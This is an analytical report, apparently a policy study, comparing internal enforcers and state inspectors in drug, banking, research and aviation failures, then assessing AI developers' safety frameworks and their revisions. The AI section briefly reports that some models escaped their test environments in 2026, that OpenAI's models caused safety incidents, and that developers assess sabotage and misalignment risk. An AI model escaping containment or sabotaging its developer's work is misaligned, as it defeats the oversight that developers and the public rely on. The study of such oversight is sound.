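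The FDA's India office tried surprise and short-notice visits after its new head, Altaf Lal, won approval for a pilot in December 2013. The journalist Katherine Eban describes an early visit, to a Ranbaxy plant in northern India, in a book extract reproduced by the blog Chemjobber (2019). The investigators had planned to arrive on a Monday but feared that the managers had heard, so they came on Sunday and found workers backdating documents. Ranbaxy was already notorious for false data, so this case is weak evidence of how common the practice was.

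Congress later told the FDA to run another pilot. It was under way in India by April 2022, but Covid restrictions were still delaying it in China, according to RAPS's *Unannounced FDA inspections have started in India, not China*. This pilot produced better evidence than the earlier one. *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (Ball, 2025) describes a working paper that compares the same Indian plants before the pilot, when they had ample notice of inspections, and during it, when they had none. The odds of the worst grade were nearly 250 percent higher without notice.

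A 250 percent increase multiplies the odds by 3.5. If, hypothetically, 10 percent of announced inspections ended in the worst grade, odds of 1 to 9, then about 28 percent of surprise inspections at the same plants would. Because each plant is compared with itself, the difference can't be explained by the FDA surprising only the bad plants. But the surprise visits came later, some of them after the long pandemic pause, so the plants may have got worse by then. The effect is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

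Ball also reported that drugs from Indian plants with announced inspections were linked to significantly more serious side effects than drugs from similar American plants with unannounced ones. This comparison is much weaker because the plants differ in country as well as in inspection notice. Older generic drugs from India face intense price pressure, which gives firms a reason to cut corners whether or not inspections are announced.

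When the FDA announced its expansion of surprise visits in May 2025, it said that even with advance notice it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Two of its officials, Miller and Zeta, in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, have since published figures for its two main foreign offices:

| FDA office | Inspections, fiscal year 2025 | Unannounced | Inspections, fiscal year 2026 to date | Unannounced |
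|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 139 | 47% | 76 | 87% |
| China | 192 | 19% | 114 | 61% |

In China the number of surprise inspections roughly doubled, from about 36 in a full year to about 70 in part of the next. In India the number had only matched the previous year's total of about 65, and the surprise share of inspections rose mainly because the office made so few announced visits. Miller and Zeta do not report what the surprise visits found. If Ball's estimate is right, the rate of bad grades should rise sharply in both countries, and the FDA could publish that rate.

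Surprise inspections abroad have practical limits. Bioprocess Online (2025) notes that China withheld visas, which helped create a backlog of inspections there, and that language barriers and constant travel lead investigators to quit. A host government that controls visas can also learn that an inspector is coming.

American drug shortages rose from 154 in 2007 to 456 in 2012, and quality problems in manufacturing were a major cause. Stricter inspection could also add to shortages if plants cut production while they fix what inspectors find, but in a later study, Wang, Anand, Ball and Park found that bad inspection results were followed by fewer shortages, as Gies Business (2025) reports. One plausible reason is that a plant that repairs a fault under pressure avoids a longer breakdown later.

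### What inspectors' records leave out

All of this evidence depends on what inspectors noticed and chose to record. A plant in Florida passed an FDA inspection while it was making products contaminated with bacteria, according to KFF Health News' *Tainted Drugs*. A database of grades would count that visit as evidence of a clean plant. The plant's owner, PharmaTech, has denied the claims against it in court.

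Older research on factory safety has the same problem. *Longitudinal Patterns of Compliance with OSHA Health and Safety Regulations* followed American manufacturing plants from 1972 to 1983 and found that OSHA inspections reduced a plant's expected citations by three on average. More than half of the reduction came from plants moving into full compliance. This looks like the renewal that Anand and colleagues found in drug plants. But the device study shows that an inspector who knows a plant may also record fewer violations, so citations could fall even if compliance did not improve.

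Ball and his colleagues used recalls to avoid this problem. Ball called recalls "hard to manipulate" in Cutting Tool Engineering's account of the study. But in 2025 he told the Senate that firms have some discretion over drug recalls, which is why his later work uses reports of side effects from outside the firm. An inspection can also cause a recall. Macher and colleagues note that a voluntary recall is the most common result of the FDA's worst grade for a drug plant. If the same is true for devices, bad grades predict recalls partly because they cause them.

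Inspectors also choose which sites to visit. In 2026 the FDA began a pilot of one-day inspections at sites chosen by risk, and most of the first 46 or so ended with no action, according to FDA Law Blog's *One Day at a Time* (2026). The sites may have been sound, or a day may have been too short to find problems. Having a second team inspect a few of these sites, picked at random, for a full week would show which explanation is right.

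### How long plans and promises last

Studies of pollution can use emissions data instead of inspectors' grades, although companies usually report the emissions themselves. Three such studies follow American factories that planned or promised to improve.

Lori Bennear's 2007 study, *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, examined laws in fourteen states that required plants to plan reductions in toxic chemicals. Bennear compared plants in those states with plants in other states, about 31,000 in all. The laws were associated with a fall of roughly 30 percent in reported releases, but the difference faded, and after about six years she could no longer detect it.

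The plants may have used up their cheap improvements in those six years, which would mean the plans had worked, or planning may have drifted into form-filling. The emissions data fit both explanations. The first is less reassuring for AI, because each new model can bring new dangers and a developer's planning is never finished.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, a programme with less legal backing. The American chemical industry's trade association created it after gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members had to commit to codes of good practice, but in the programme's early years the association neither had outsiders check them nor expelled those that fell short. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical firms between 1987 and 1996.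 Members improved no faster than the other firms, and by some measures more slowly.

King and Lenox conclude that a programme like this attracts firms that want a good reputation without the expense. Firms that polluted more had more to gain from joining, so the members were not typical, but a programme that worked should still have made them improve faster than before. AI developers' early voluntary safety commitments had much the same structure.

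Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when companies keep their promises to police themselves. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find and disclose their own violations and promise to keep policing themselves. Pharma Manufacturing's *Does Corporate "Self-Regulation" Work?* reports that, in related work by Toffel, companies were most likely to disclose violations if they had recently been inspected or cited and could expect immunity.

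In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel followed facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which ones kept their promises to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to do so when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of compliance. Short and Toffel infer that self-policing can draw on a company's own wish to obey the law but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

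The finding about threats is hard to interpret, because regulators probably threaten the companies they trust least. The finding about surveillance is more useful for AI law. California sends nobody to check whether developers keep the promises in their safety frameworks. On Short and Toffel's evidence, close surveillance makes companies more likely to keep such promises, and it would matter most for the developers with the worst records.

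## Case reports of failure by internal enforcers and by inspectors

After a disaster, investigators can read emails, question staff under oath and find warnings that inspectors never recorded. They have done this for five American failures at a drug maker, two banks, a university and an aircraft manufacturer. In the first four cases below, the people closest to the problem worked for the organisation, but in the fifth, Silicon Valley Bank, state examiners had seen the weaknesses themselves.

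### Ranbaxy's invented test results

Ranbaxy, then one of India's largest drug makers, sold generic medicines worldwide. Regulators approve such drugs largely on the company's own test data. In 2004 its new head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked an information manager, Dinesh Thakur, to check whether Ranbaxy's data were genuine. Katherine Eban's 2019 book *Bottle of Lies* describes how Thakur's team went through the records country by country and found fabricated data behind more than 200 products. Kumar presented the findings to a committee of directors, which did not tell the authorities. He soon resigned, and Thakur left the following year.

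Thakur worked outside the quality unit, whose job was to catch such fraud. He could see it because his assignment let him compare data from many departments, whereas a chemist who backdated one test might have known only about that test.

The FDA learned of the fraud in August 2005, when Thakur wrote to it under a false name. Its investigators visited one of the plants early in 2006, but the agency did not block imports from two plants until September 2008. In 2012 the company accepted a court order on its manufacturing. Its American subsidiary pleaded guilty in May 2013 to seven felonies, including selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud and lying to the government (Eban 2013, *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’*).

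The company also admitted to keeping incomplete test records and failing to alert the FDA, as required, about drugs that broke down too quickly. It kept distributing an acne drug for thirteen months after the drug failed a stability test, according to Get Nick Law's *Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations*.

HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) records that Ranbaxy paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims. Prosecutors charged no executives. The parent company replied that the conduct was several years old and that its current management had cooperated fully, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). The conduct was that old mainly because the case had taken almost eight years from Thakur's first message.

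### TD Bank's cheap compliance programme

TD Bank, then the tenth-largest bank in the United States with about $367 billion in assets, pleaded guilty in October 2024. The charges included conspiring to fail to maintain an anti-money-laundering programme and to fail to file accurate reports on cash transactions, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). The bank had compliance officers, monitoring software and independent testers, as the law requires, but it held down spending on compliance under what prosecutors called a "flat cost paradigm". Legal Newsline's *TD Bank pleads guilty in $1.8B resolution over money laundering violations* (2024) reports that the bank had put profits above compliance for over a decade.

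As a result, according to the statement of facts that accompanied the plea, the bank's automated system did not monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, from 2018 until April 2024. Internal auditors, consultants and regulators had all warned about weaknesses in the system, and senior compliance executives knew about the weaknesses. These executives were the internal enforcers, but they worked within the budget limit instead of reporting that the programme could not do its job.

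Branch staff noticed the laundering without any software. One customer, Da Ying Sze, moved more than $470 million through the bank, much of it in cash that his associates carried into branches, and he gave employees gift cards worth over $57,000. A branch manager told regional managers that the deposits were getting out of hand and that the tellers were uncomfortable. When a branch employee asked how a day of large cash purchases could not be money laundering, a colleague in the back office replied that it "100% is". The bank filed reports on Sze's cash deposits, but over 500 of them did not name him as the person behind the money.

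Federal investigators uncovered much of this by pursuing the launderers. Sze pleaded guilty in early 2022, more than two and a half years before the bank did. Regulators also had an earlier warning in 2013, when they fined TD Bank $37.5 million for failing to report suspicious transactions by a Florida lawyer who ran a Ponzi scheme, but the underspending continued.

TD Bank's penalties in 2024 came to more than $3 billion, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024). The bank also had to review its whole anti-money-laundering programme, according to JURIST's *TD Bank pleads guilty to violating anti-money laundering law* (2024). The Comptroller of the Currency also capped its American assets, which VoterVoice's *NJ's TD Bank pleads guilty to US charges, will pay $3 billion* describes as a rare step. For a bank that had neglected compliance to grow, a cap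 on growth may deter more than a fine because it removes the benefit of the offence for as long as it lasts. The regulator can lift the cap when the programme works.

### A volunteer's death at Johns Hopkins

In May 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician, inhaled hexamethonium in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. Hexamethonium was an old blood-pressure drug that doctors had given by other routes. Five days later she was in intensive care, and she died on 2 June, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2002).

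The university's review board had approved the study without knowing how dangerous the drug could be. In the 1950s, medical journals had published reports of lung damage in patients on hexamethonium, but the lead researcher, Alkis Togias, had missed them. The first volunteer to inhale the drug developed a cough and shortness of breath. Togias did not report this to the board before he gave the drug to others, including Roche, the third volunteer.

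The board had full authority to forbid the study, and no manager overruled it. It let the study go ahead partly because it relied on information the researcher supplied. Togias had filed no application with the FDA to use the drug in this way, and the university's own inquiry concluded that the board should have asked him to get the agency's opinion, according to *Hospital halts research after volunteer's death*. The inquiry noted in the board's defence that earlier lung studies had used inhaled hexamethonium without incident.

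On 19 July, within seven weeks of the death, the federal office that oversees review boards (OHRP) suspended almost all the university's federally funded research on people, about 2,400 studies. California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research* reports that the office's letter accused Togias of withholding "critical information" about the drug from the board, and also listed failures by the board. The office found that the medical school's boards did not individually present or discuss most protocols at a full meeting. This practice came to light only after the death, though a visitor could have noticed it by reading the minutes or sitting in on a meeting.

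The medical school called the suspension "unwarranted, unnecessary, paralyzing and precipitous", according to News On 6's *JOHNS HOPKINS' studies involving human subjects suspended following healthy volunteer's death*. Its dean said that patients needed the therapies under study. The office let most of the research resume within days, with conditions. Simon Whitney blames this and other shutdowns for the later caution of review boards. The suspension showed that the state could punish a university severely, but the punishment also affected thousands of patients in studies unrelated to asthma.

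In a later letter, OHRP praised the board at one Hopkins hospital, Bayview, for the quality of its reviews since the suspension, but still raised concerns about how the boards ran their meetings. Boards at the same university, under the same rules and regulator, evidently differed in how well they worked.

### Boeing's employees as government certifiers

American aviation law takes self-governance further than any of the regimes above. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Organization Designation Authorization* programme lets a manufacturer's own employees approve parts of a design and certify finished aircraft on the government's behalf. Boeing therefore pays the people who approve the aeroplanes it sells. When it developed the 737 MAX, it had about 1,500 such employees, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw their work. The FAA had previously appointed Boeing's certifying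 engineers itself, and they reported to FAA officials, but under the newer system Boeing selected them and they reported to Boeing managers.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and found the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The U.S. House transportation committee reported in 2020 that several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

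Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots had to train for the MAX in a simulator, so it had a strong reason to keep the MCAS software from attracting attention. In 2013 Boeing staff decided not to describe MCAS as a new function outside the company, because doing so might bring more scrutiny and more training. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed.

The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey. Of the certifying employees who responded, 39 percent had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. These answers do not show that employees gave in to pressure, and the survey does not link any of them to a decision about MCAS. The true shares may have been higher, because the employees were answering their own employer. In 2024, an expert panel required by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation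 of the unit had reduced the opportunity for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

The FAA learned how dangerous the MCAS software was from accidents. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people. The United States grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, later than most other countries. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to settle a charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

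The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue *airworthiness certificates*, which confirm that an individual finished plane is safe to fly, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's wider authorisation for three years. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these planes in alternating weeks (FAA 2025). Over eight months the FAA saw comparable production quality in both sets of weeks, and on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume certifying all MAX and 787 planes (FAA 2026).

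The alternating weeks were a sensible test because similar planes from the same factory passed through both systems. Few regulators have compared an internal enforcer with state inspectors so directly. But Boeing's certifiers knew that the FAA was comparing results and would be back the following week, and they may work less carefully when neither is true. The test also covered only whether Boeing built each plane to the approved design. The MAX's design was dangerous, so a perfectly built plane with a valid certificate could still have crashed. The FAA says it will continue to inspect and audit the factory, but the comparison provides no evidence on whether Boeing's employees would now report a design flaw.

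### Silicon Valley Bank's examiners

Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It took large deposits from technology companies, 94 percent of them above the limit for deposit insurance, and put much of the money into bonds that would lose value if interest rates rose. The bank failed its own tests of whether it could survive a wave of withdrawals. According to *Key Takeaways*, the summary of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review, managers changed the bank's assumptions to make its risks look smaller instead of fully dealing with them. The bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022.

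In their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, state examiners noted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding on it until November 2022. In November 2021 they issued six findings about the bank's ability to meet withdrawals. That autumn the team considered grading the bank's governance as deficient. It decided against this because a previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier, and the new team thought it had too little support for the change.

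The downgrade in August 2022 should normally have led to a private memorandum of understanding with the bank, but officials were still passing the draft between agencies when the bank failed almost seven months later. On 1 December 2022, the examiners had sent senior Federal Reserve officials a memo that identified withdrawals as the bank's greatest exposure in a recession. Depositors took out more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and California closed the bank the next day.

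The people who checked the examiners' work did not correct the delay. The Federal Reserve notes that in 2022 its Board in Washington rated the San Francisco Reserve Bank's supervision of large banks as "Strong", the highest grade. The Board's staff also took part in the supervision they were grading.

Reviewers disagree about why the examiners were slow. The 2023 review partly blamed a change of policy under Randal Quarles, then the Board's vice chair for supervision. Staff said in interviews that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued instead that the examiners had been assertive about the wrong things, such as compliance processes. The 31 findings open when the bank failed give that argument some support, since 13 concerned computer systems and data, six withdrawals and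 one interest rates.

Starling, a consulting firm working for the Federal Reserve, reached a third view in September 2026. It found that staff "knew, or should have known" about the vulnerabilities by March 2022, and that examiners thought doing nothing was safer for them personally than risking a wrong action. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that the firm denied that the looser rules had caused the delay. In a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators had already questioned the firm's independence because of its apparent ties to Quarles, whom the findings clear. The Federal Reserve has not published the full report. The preliminary findings are more a new interpretation than new evidence, because they mainly reassess three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new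 insights for later*).

The two Federal Reserve reviews agree that examiners had the information and hesitated. The earlier review explains the cause more convincingly. Quarles had left the post in October 2021, before the worst of the problems, but examiners can keep the habits they formed under an official after that official leaves. In 2018 the Board had also raised the size at which a bank came under closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion. This delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years, so the bank was already very large when the experienced team arrived.

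The Federal Reserve now requires examination teams to report every month any matter on which they were unsure whether to act. This should let senior officials see where examiners hesitated, but it will help less if those officials discourage action. Senators have asked about reports that the current vice chair pressured examiners or removed some of them after bank executives complained, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*. Nobody has established whether this happened. If it did, banks had more influence over a state inspector's job than the law implies.

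### Where enforcement broke down

The deterrence formula divides enforcement into detection, reporting and sanction, and each was the weakest step in at least one of these cases.

| Case | Who saw the problem early? | Whom did they tell? | What did the state do, and when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranbaxy | An internal team, in 2004 | Directors; then one member told the FDA | Blocked imports three years after the tip |
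| TD Bank | Auditors, compliance executives and branch staff | Their managers | Fined the bank lightly in 2013 and heavily in 2024 |
| Johns Hopkins | The researcher saw a first volunteer fall ill; the board knew nothing | Nobody on the board | Suspended research within seven weeks of the death |
| Boeing | Employees certifying for the FAA | Colleagues, but not the FAA | Grounded the MAX after a second crash |
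| Silicon Valley Bank | State examiners, from 2020 | The bank and senior officials | Downgraded the bank in 2022; a further agreement was still in draft at the failure |

Detection was weakest at Johns Hopkins, where the board lacked the facts and did not look hard enough for them. At Ranbaxy and Boeing, insiders had the facts, but reporting to the state failed. Sanction failed at Silicon Valley Bank. TD Bank had trouble at every stage. A small budget kept its software from detecting transactions, managers did little with what the branches told them, and the first fine changed nothing.

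In every case except Hopkins, someone whose job included watching for trouble, or whom the company had asked to look, understood the danger well before the public did. This supports the prediction that when an internal enforcer fails badly, someone inside usually knew. At Hopkins, one person had seen a warning sign but apparently did not understand what it meant.

Ranbaxy's quality unit, the Hopkins board and Boeing's certifiers all had a veto, but that did not prevent the failures either. A veto works only if its holder hears about the danger and is not afraid to act on it. The Hopkins board did not hear about the danger, and many of Boeing's certifiers feared the consequences of speaking up.

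More independence would probably have helped the enforcers at Boeing and TD Bank, who depended on the managers they had to resist. It would have helped less at Hopkins, where the board needed better information. It would have had no obvious benefit at Silicon Valley Bank, where the examiners already worked for the state but needed permission, or perhaps an obligation, to act before they felt certain.

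### Whistleblowers and accidents

Ranbaxy is the only one of these cases in which the state first learned of the problem from an insider. Deaths exposed the failures at Hopkins and Boeing, and a criminal investigation of TD Bank's customers exposed much of what had gone wrong there. Routine inspection found the weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank, but the public learned of them during the run on the bank.

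The False Claims Act gave Thakur an unusual incentive. It lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government, and the court keeps the suit secret while officials investigate. If the government joins the suit and wins, the person normally receives between 15 and 25 percent of the money recovered. The court unsealed Thakur's suit on the day of the guilty plea, and he received about $48 million. He could sue because public programmes had paid for the drugs. A Boeing engineer worried about a design, or a teller worried about bags of cash, had no obvious claim of this kind. Most of Sze's deposits came before 2021, when Congress created rewards for reporting money laundering, which it strengthened the next year. California's frontier AI law protects employees who report but does not pay them.

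A whistleblower can detect and report a violation but can't punish it. Thakur had documents and detailed knowledge of the business, and the FDA still took three years to block the drugs. Insiders may also miss the fault that matters most. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged Boeing in the summer of 2018 to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. He was right that the factory was under severe strain, but investigators traced both crashes mainly to MCAS, which he had not warned about.

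Rules that encourage insiders to report problems work best when the state has people who can evaluate the reports. Otherwise, a regulator may receive a true warning among many mistaken ones and be unable to identify it.

### The cases nobody hears about

These five cases became famous because enforcement failed. When a quality unit rejects a contaminated batch of tablets, no newspaper reports it. Banks are not allowed to reveal that they filed a suspicious activity report. Successes usually become known only when the same danger caused harm elsewhere. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve thalidomide in 1960 and 1961, and she is remembered for it because the drug injured thousands of babies in other countries. Without those injuries, her repeated requests for more data might have looked like needless delay.

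Case reports therefore cannot show how often internal enforcers or inspectors fail. They also make warnings look more useful than they were at the time. In an invented example, 5 of 100 firms suffer a disaster, and investigators find ignored warnings in the files of 4 of them. Another 38 firms have similar warnings in their files but never suffer a disaster. An official who read every file beforehand would have found warnings at 42 firms, only 4 of which went on to have a disaster.

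Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings, about three times the average at similar banks, according to Michael Barr, who oversaw the Federal Reserve's 2023 review. The count is less damning than it looks, because those other banks also had unresolved findings and most of them survived. The review also describes an earlier study by the Federal Reserve's inspector general of 35 banks that failed between 2009 and 2011, which found that many examiners had seen the main risks but hadn't acted in time. These failures make it unlikely that Silicon Valley Bank was an isolated case, but they don't show how often examiners saw similar risks and acted in time, because the study didn't include the banks they saved.

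The documents have biases. A guilty plea states facts that prosecutors and the company negotiated, and both had reasons to leave things out. The committee's majority staff wrote the House report on Boeing. The Federal Reserve examined itself in its first review, and its page on the *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes that earlier work as hurried and limited in scope. Emails and dated findings are more reliable than explanations of motive, which people gave later and often with their careers at stake.

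## The record of AI developers under their own safety frameworks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the idea of safety frameworks for AI developers. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven more companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies have revised their frameworks repeatedly, and critics accuse several companies of violating them. In 2026, some models escaped from their test environments, which was a harder test of the companies' controls than any audit had been.

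### Who can stop a release

Anthropic's experts assess the dangers of its models and draft a *Risk Report* every three to six months. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the *Responsible Scaling Officer*, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. They send the decision, the report and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

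Directors therefore usually hear of a decision after executives have made it. However, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if the decision depends heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that Anthropic's model adds little danger because rivals' models are dangerous too. That check is well placed, because a company under commercial pressure could use the argument to excuse almost any release.

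The officer must approve relevant decisions on development and release. This comes close to a veto, but the policy doesn't settle who prevails if the officer and the chief executive disagree. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Someone of that rank can stand up to a chief executive, but also has a large stake in the company's success. The European Code bars the executive who monitors risk from also running research.

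OpenAI's internal enforcer, the Safety Advisory Group, can only advise against a release, so it has less formal power than a drug maker's quality unit, which can reject a batch. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the group consists of company leaders from different departments and recommends safeguards. The company's top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

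Google DeepMind builds its framework around *critical capability levels*, the points at which a model's abilities could cause severe harm if the company did nothing to prevent it. The February 2025 version left approval of the company's response to "appropriate" corporate bodies and named three internal councils as examples. That wording makes it hard for an outsider to hold any one person responsible.

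Employees who think their company is breaking its policy have different options at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's staff can report anonymously and can choose to report to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets a quarterly summary of all reports, and prompt notice of any the company substantiates that involve a material safety risk. At OpenAI, an employee who wants the company to disclose an incident but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The appeal only helps if someone below senior leadership is hiding the problem.

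### What the companies changed

| Change | Old commitment | New commitment | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Secure dangerous models against theft, except by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Also exclude other sophisticated insiders | The main danger came from many users getting round safeguards, not from a few employees stealing a model |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Do not train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Delay only under stated conditions that depend on competitors | If one developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace |
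| Anthropic, February 2026 | Meet a much higher security standard as models become more dangerous | Recommend that standard to the whole industry | One company can't secure the industry alone |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance | Show them to at least 200 employees | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely as the company grows |
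| OpenAI, October 2026 | Restrict internet access during frontier training | Allow no live internet access during frontier training | A series of safety incidents |

The second of these changes drew the most criticism. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, point out that the old promise to pause had an exception in a footnote, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent protections. OpenAI gave itself a similar exception in April 2025, though it promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily think the company had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

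Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it clearly leads the field and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic has not matched them. It remains free to pause at other times. The rewrite also introduced the Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments.

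The February rewrite also removed the threshold at which Anthropic had to write a detailed case that it had controlled the risk of sabotage. Under the old policy, a model reached this threshold once it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than the company liked.

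The new threshold is much higher. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to be doubling the overall pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, normal progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, so two years' progress in one would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). In July Anthropic clarified that the second test measures total progress. If AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but other sources of progress slowed so that the total stayed at 9, the model would not cross the threshold by that test.

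Anthropic had a reasonable explanation for the clarification, which was that it wants to detect runaway acceleration rather than steady progress. It had also promised a sabotage report on every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 even though the old threshold did not require it. But the company replaced a test that its next models were likely to fail with one they were likely to pass, and it assessed its own models under both tests.

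### Learning from evidence or giving way to competition

The best argument for the February rewrite is that the earlier commitments made it harder to be honest about risk. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Karnofsky as describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting to them could force a ruinous pause. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. German banks were in a similar position when their own risk estimates set their capital requirements, and those estimates were too low.

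The new policy reduces that pressure by making it easier to admit danger. Anthropic can report that a risk is high, explain why it is going ahead anyway, and leave the public to react. In the deterrence formula, this may raise the chance that the company reports a danger, but it lowers the chance that the report has consequences. Williams and Freund came to accept the change because they doubted Anthropic would ever have paused under the old promise, and they prefer an honest policy to a strict one the company would abandon when it mattered.

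Competition is an equally plausible explanation, and Anthropic gives it openly. The policy describes a world in which careful developers pause and careless ones take over, but adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", so the company gave up its promise before anyone had forced it to. Mowshowitz's critical review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the reports.

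OpenAI's later conduct slightly weakens the competitive argument. It paused parts of its frontier work twice in two months while rivals kept going, and then continued to develop its leading model, Astra. But the first pause lasted two weeks and the second at most eleven days. Anthropic feared a much longer pause, since Karnofsky considers the highest standard of protection against theft currently unattainable.

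Most of the commitments that Anthropic loosened, such as the pause and the higher security standard, could have delayed a release or cost a great deal. The ones it tightened mainly concern scrutiny. In April 2026, for example, it let the Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewer. OpenAI accepted costly new limits on training, but only after its models had caused incidents. If companies were simply learning from evidence, one would expect them to tighten costly commitments more often before anything went wrong.

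Anthropic announced and defended the February rewrite, however, so "drift" is the wrong word for it. The May 2025 change is closer to drift. Anthropic changed a footnote about insiders eight days before it first applied the relevant security standard, to Claude Opus 4. It published that change with reasons too, but a reader would have had to compare versions to notice that the standard had become easier to meet.

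The law made these revisions less risky for the companies than they might seem. Shortly before SB 53 came into force, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, which Gallagher calls much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. OpenAI (2026) published its own compliance framework in May, and describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law's requirements. Both companies have placed their most demanding promises outside the document written for the regulator. A false statement about risk management could still break the law, but a state official would find it harder to enforce the promises themselves.

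### Alleged breaches and the replies

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks developers' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classed the model as its first with High capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, who presents the group's findings, that classification should have triggered safeguards against *misalignment*, a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

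OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, and it did not think this one could. But it said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside critics, Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found the wording clear. Even if OpenAI's reading is right, a safeguard that depends on an ability nobody can reliably measure may never apply. California's attorney general decides whether to enforce SB 53, and the attorney general's office said at the time that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

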